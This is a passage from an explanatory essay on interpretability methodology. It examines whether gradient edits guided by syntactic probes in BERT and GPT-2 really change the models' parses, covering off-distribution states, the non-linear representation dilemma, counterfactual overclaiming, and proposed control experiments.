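Grant and colleagues acknowledge that reducing divergence doesn't guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive, and that they have no general way to identify harmful divergence. An average of real states can also be unnatural. In their circuit, the average of the two real A states is $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, which the network classifies as B. If we replace each edited state in the table with the nearest mixture of real A states, both become this average and fail, including the one that used a normal route. Grant and colleagues take such a failure as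 confirmation that divergence caused the original success, but the average itself can cause the failure.

One could add a similar loss to a gradient edit, so that each step lowers the probe loss and keeps the state near real ones. This would require real states with the desired parse, which would have to come from unambiguous sentences.

### Maps that fit the output

Another objection to non-linear methods is that a flexible enough method can find whatever its users are looking for. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a version of this for causal abstraction, an approach that tests whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. Researchers learn a reversible map from the hidden state to new coordinates and assign some of these to each variable in the algorithm. They then swap those coordinates between inputs and check whether the network's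 output changes as the algorithm predicts. The usual way to learn the map is DAS, which normally learns a linear one.

Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any reversible function, a perfect match exists between any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as sentences can.
- Different inputs produce different states in every layer.
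- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to represent the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because every input has its own state, so an unrestricted map can act as a lookup table that sends each combination of swapped values to a state with the required output.

The experiments show that such maps can also be learned in practice. The researchers tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". Their algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded the order of the names. Non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size, although these models can't do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match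 only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model. The non-linear map failed when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences, so its earlier success depended heavily on the particular names.

Gradient edits avoid the main problem because a probe is trained on parses and never on the effect of an edit, whereas DAS trains its map to make the model's output match the algorithm. The probe's training doesn't push it to make "were" more likely after an edit towards a parse with joined nouns. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a parse edit would produce the predicted output regardless of the network. Tucker and colleagues also trained their probes on newspaper text and tested the edits on sentences of their own, so memorising the training sentences would have been little help.

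Some of the concern applies here too. If different sentences always produce different states, a powerful enough probe could in principle read the parse from an untrained network's states, so the probe's success at parsing doesn't show that the model computes the parse. The labels can also contain information about the output, as when the next parser action depends on the next word, which GPT-2 is trained to predict.

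Researchers can also fit the output indirectly by choosing which probe to use. In 2021, Tucker and colleagues tried four kinds of probe on 25 layers and favoured the kind whose edits most clearly changed the output in the way grammar predicts. Choosing among 100 combinations of probe and layer allows far less freedom than training a non-linear map, but choosing on one set of sentences and reporting results on another would be safer. Tucker and colleagues did this in 2022 when they selected a layer for inserting correct parses.

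Following Sutter and colleagues' use of untrained models, researchers could train parse probes on a BERT with random weights and make the same edits. If the model's output also changed as grammar predicts, the effect would have to come from the method.

### Changing the output and predicting what the model would have done

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers often draw stronger causal conclusions than their evidence supports. They use Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which separates questions about association, intervention and counterfactuals. A probe that reads the parse from a hidden state shows an association. A gradient edit that makes "were" more likely shows the effect of an intervention. The counterfactual claim is that BERT would have made "were" more likely in this sentence under the other parse.

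In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. Some claims in the literature on gradient edits can also be read this way. Davies and colleagues describe their edits as "effectively simulating the model's behavior under counterfactual inputs". In 2022, Tucker and colleagues described an edited state as representing the state the model would have computed under the new parse.

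For a single sentence, we can see exactly what an edit does by rerunning BERT from the edited state. But we don't know whether BERT would ever have computed that state under the other parse. Many states fit the same parse, and they may lead to different outputs. Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of explanations that we can't distinguish with the available evidence. We would need other evidence to choose between them.

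It is also unclear what should stay the same in the counterfactual. The ambiguous sentence has the same words under both parses, so BERT can't compute a different state for it unless something else changes. Adding a comma or a preceding sentence could favour the other reading, but would also change the state in ways unrelated to the parse.

Joshi and colleagues draw a similar distinction for steering, in which researchers add a fixed vector to a hidden state to change a model's behaviour. If the vector works reliably, researchers can use it to control the behaviour. To claim that it represents a concept the model uses, they should also show that it works on different kinds of text, affects only a limited part of the state and combines properly with the model's other computations. Researchers have done little of this testing on parse edits.

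A successful edit also doesn't show that the model needs the parse. If moving BERT towards a new parse changes the verb, the edit is sufficient for that change, but BERT may still choose the verb in unedited sentences mainly by other means, such as word associations. Testing this requires removing the parse, as the deletion experiments tried to do for phrase boundaries.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

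Four controls would help to determine whether a parse edit works by changing the parse.

| Control | What it tests | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Random edit of equal size | Whether any disturbance has the same effect | Davies and colleagues, in part, for word relations |
| Edit towards an irrelevant label | Whether any edit through a probe has the same effect | Davies and colleagues, for word relations |
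| Distance from real states | Whether the edited state is unnatural | Grant and colleagues, for other interventions |
| Comparison with unambiguous sentences | Whether the edited state resembles a real one with the same parse | Eisape and colleagues compared outputs, but not edited states |

None of the studies that edited parses in BERT and GPT-2 by gradient descent ran a full version of any of these controls. They usually compared edits towards opposite parses, which controls for some general damage.

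A random edit is the easiest control to run and to pass. In the earlier example with 1,024 weights, the targeted edit changed the probe's score by 5.12. A random edit of the same length would typically change it by about 0.16, because most random directions are almost perpendicular to the probe's weights. They are also likely to be almost perpendicular to whatever directions the later layers use. Beating a random edit therefore shows that the model isn't fragile, but the targeted edit could still have changed a correlated property.

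An edit towards an irrelevant label is a harder test because it follows a direction that changes some probe's output. For the coordination sentences, one could train a probe to predict the tense of the first verb, then edit the state until the probe predicts a different tense. If this raised the probability of "were" as much as a parse edit does, the parse would be a poor explanation for the increase. Davies and colleagues found that edits to irrelevant word relations replaced more than half of BERT's top predictions, so this control can expose serious problems.

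To measure how far an edited state is from real states, researchers could adapt a procedure from Grant and colleagues. They would find the nearest real states with the intended parse, compute the main directions in which these vary, and split the edited state into a part that fits this variation and a remainder. They would then add the remainder to many real states. If the output hardly changed, the remainder would probably be harmless for sentences like those tested. In 2022, Tucker and colleagues suspected that strong edits reduced accuracy because they produced off-distribution states, which this procedure could have tested.

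Unambiguous sentences would provide the real states for this test, and Eisape and colleagues already had suitable ones for GPT-2. In "Even though the band left the party", "the party" can be the object of "left", but replacing "left" with "performed" makes that reading unlikely. GPT-2 and GPT-2 XL both gave continuations such as "went on" a lower probability when the verb was "left" than when it was "performed". The researchers used this difference to study the models' ordinary behaviour, but it could also show how large an effect to expect when the parse really changes.

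Researchers could test the edit on BERT by comparing an ambiguous sentence with versions that point to one parse. "The woman saw the boy, and the dog ___ falling" favours joined clauses, while "The woman saw that the boy and the dog ___ falling" requires joined nouns. They could check whether the edit moves the ambiguous sentence's states towards those of the matching sentence. They could also replace the ambiguous sentence's states for "boy" and "dog" with those from the matching sentence, then compare the change in output with the change the gradient edit causes. They would need several ways of forcing each parse, because the comma and "that" also affect the states. If the replacement states changed the output little but the gradient edit changed it a lot, the edit would probably be working through something other than the model's normal use of the parse.
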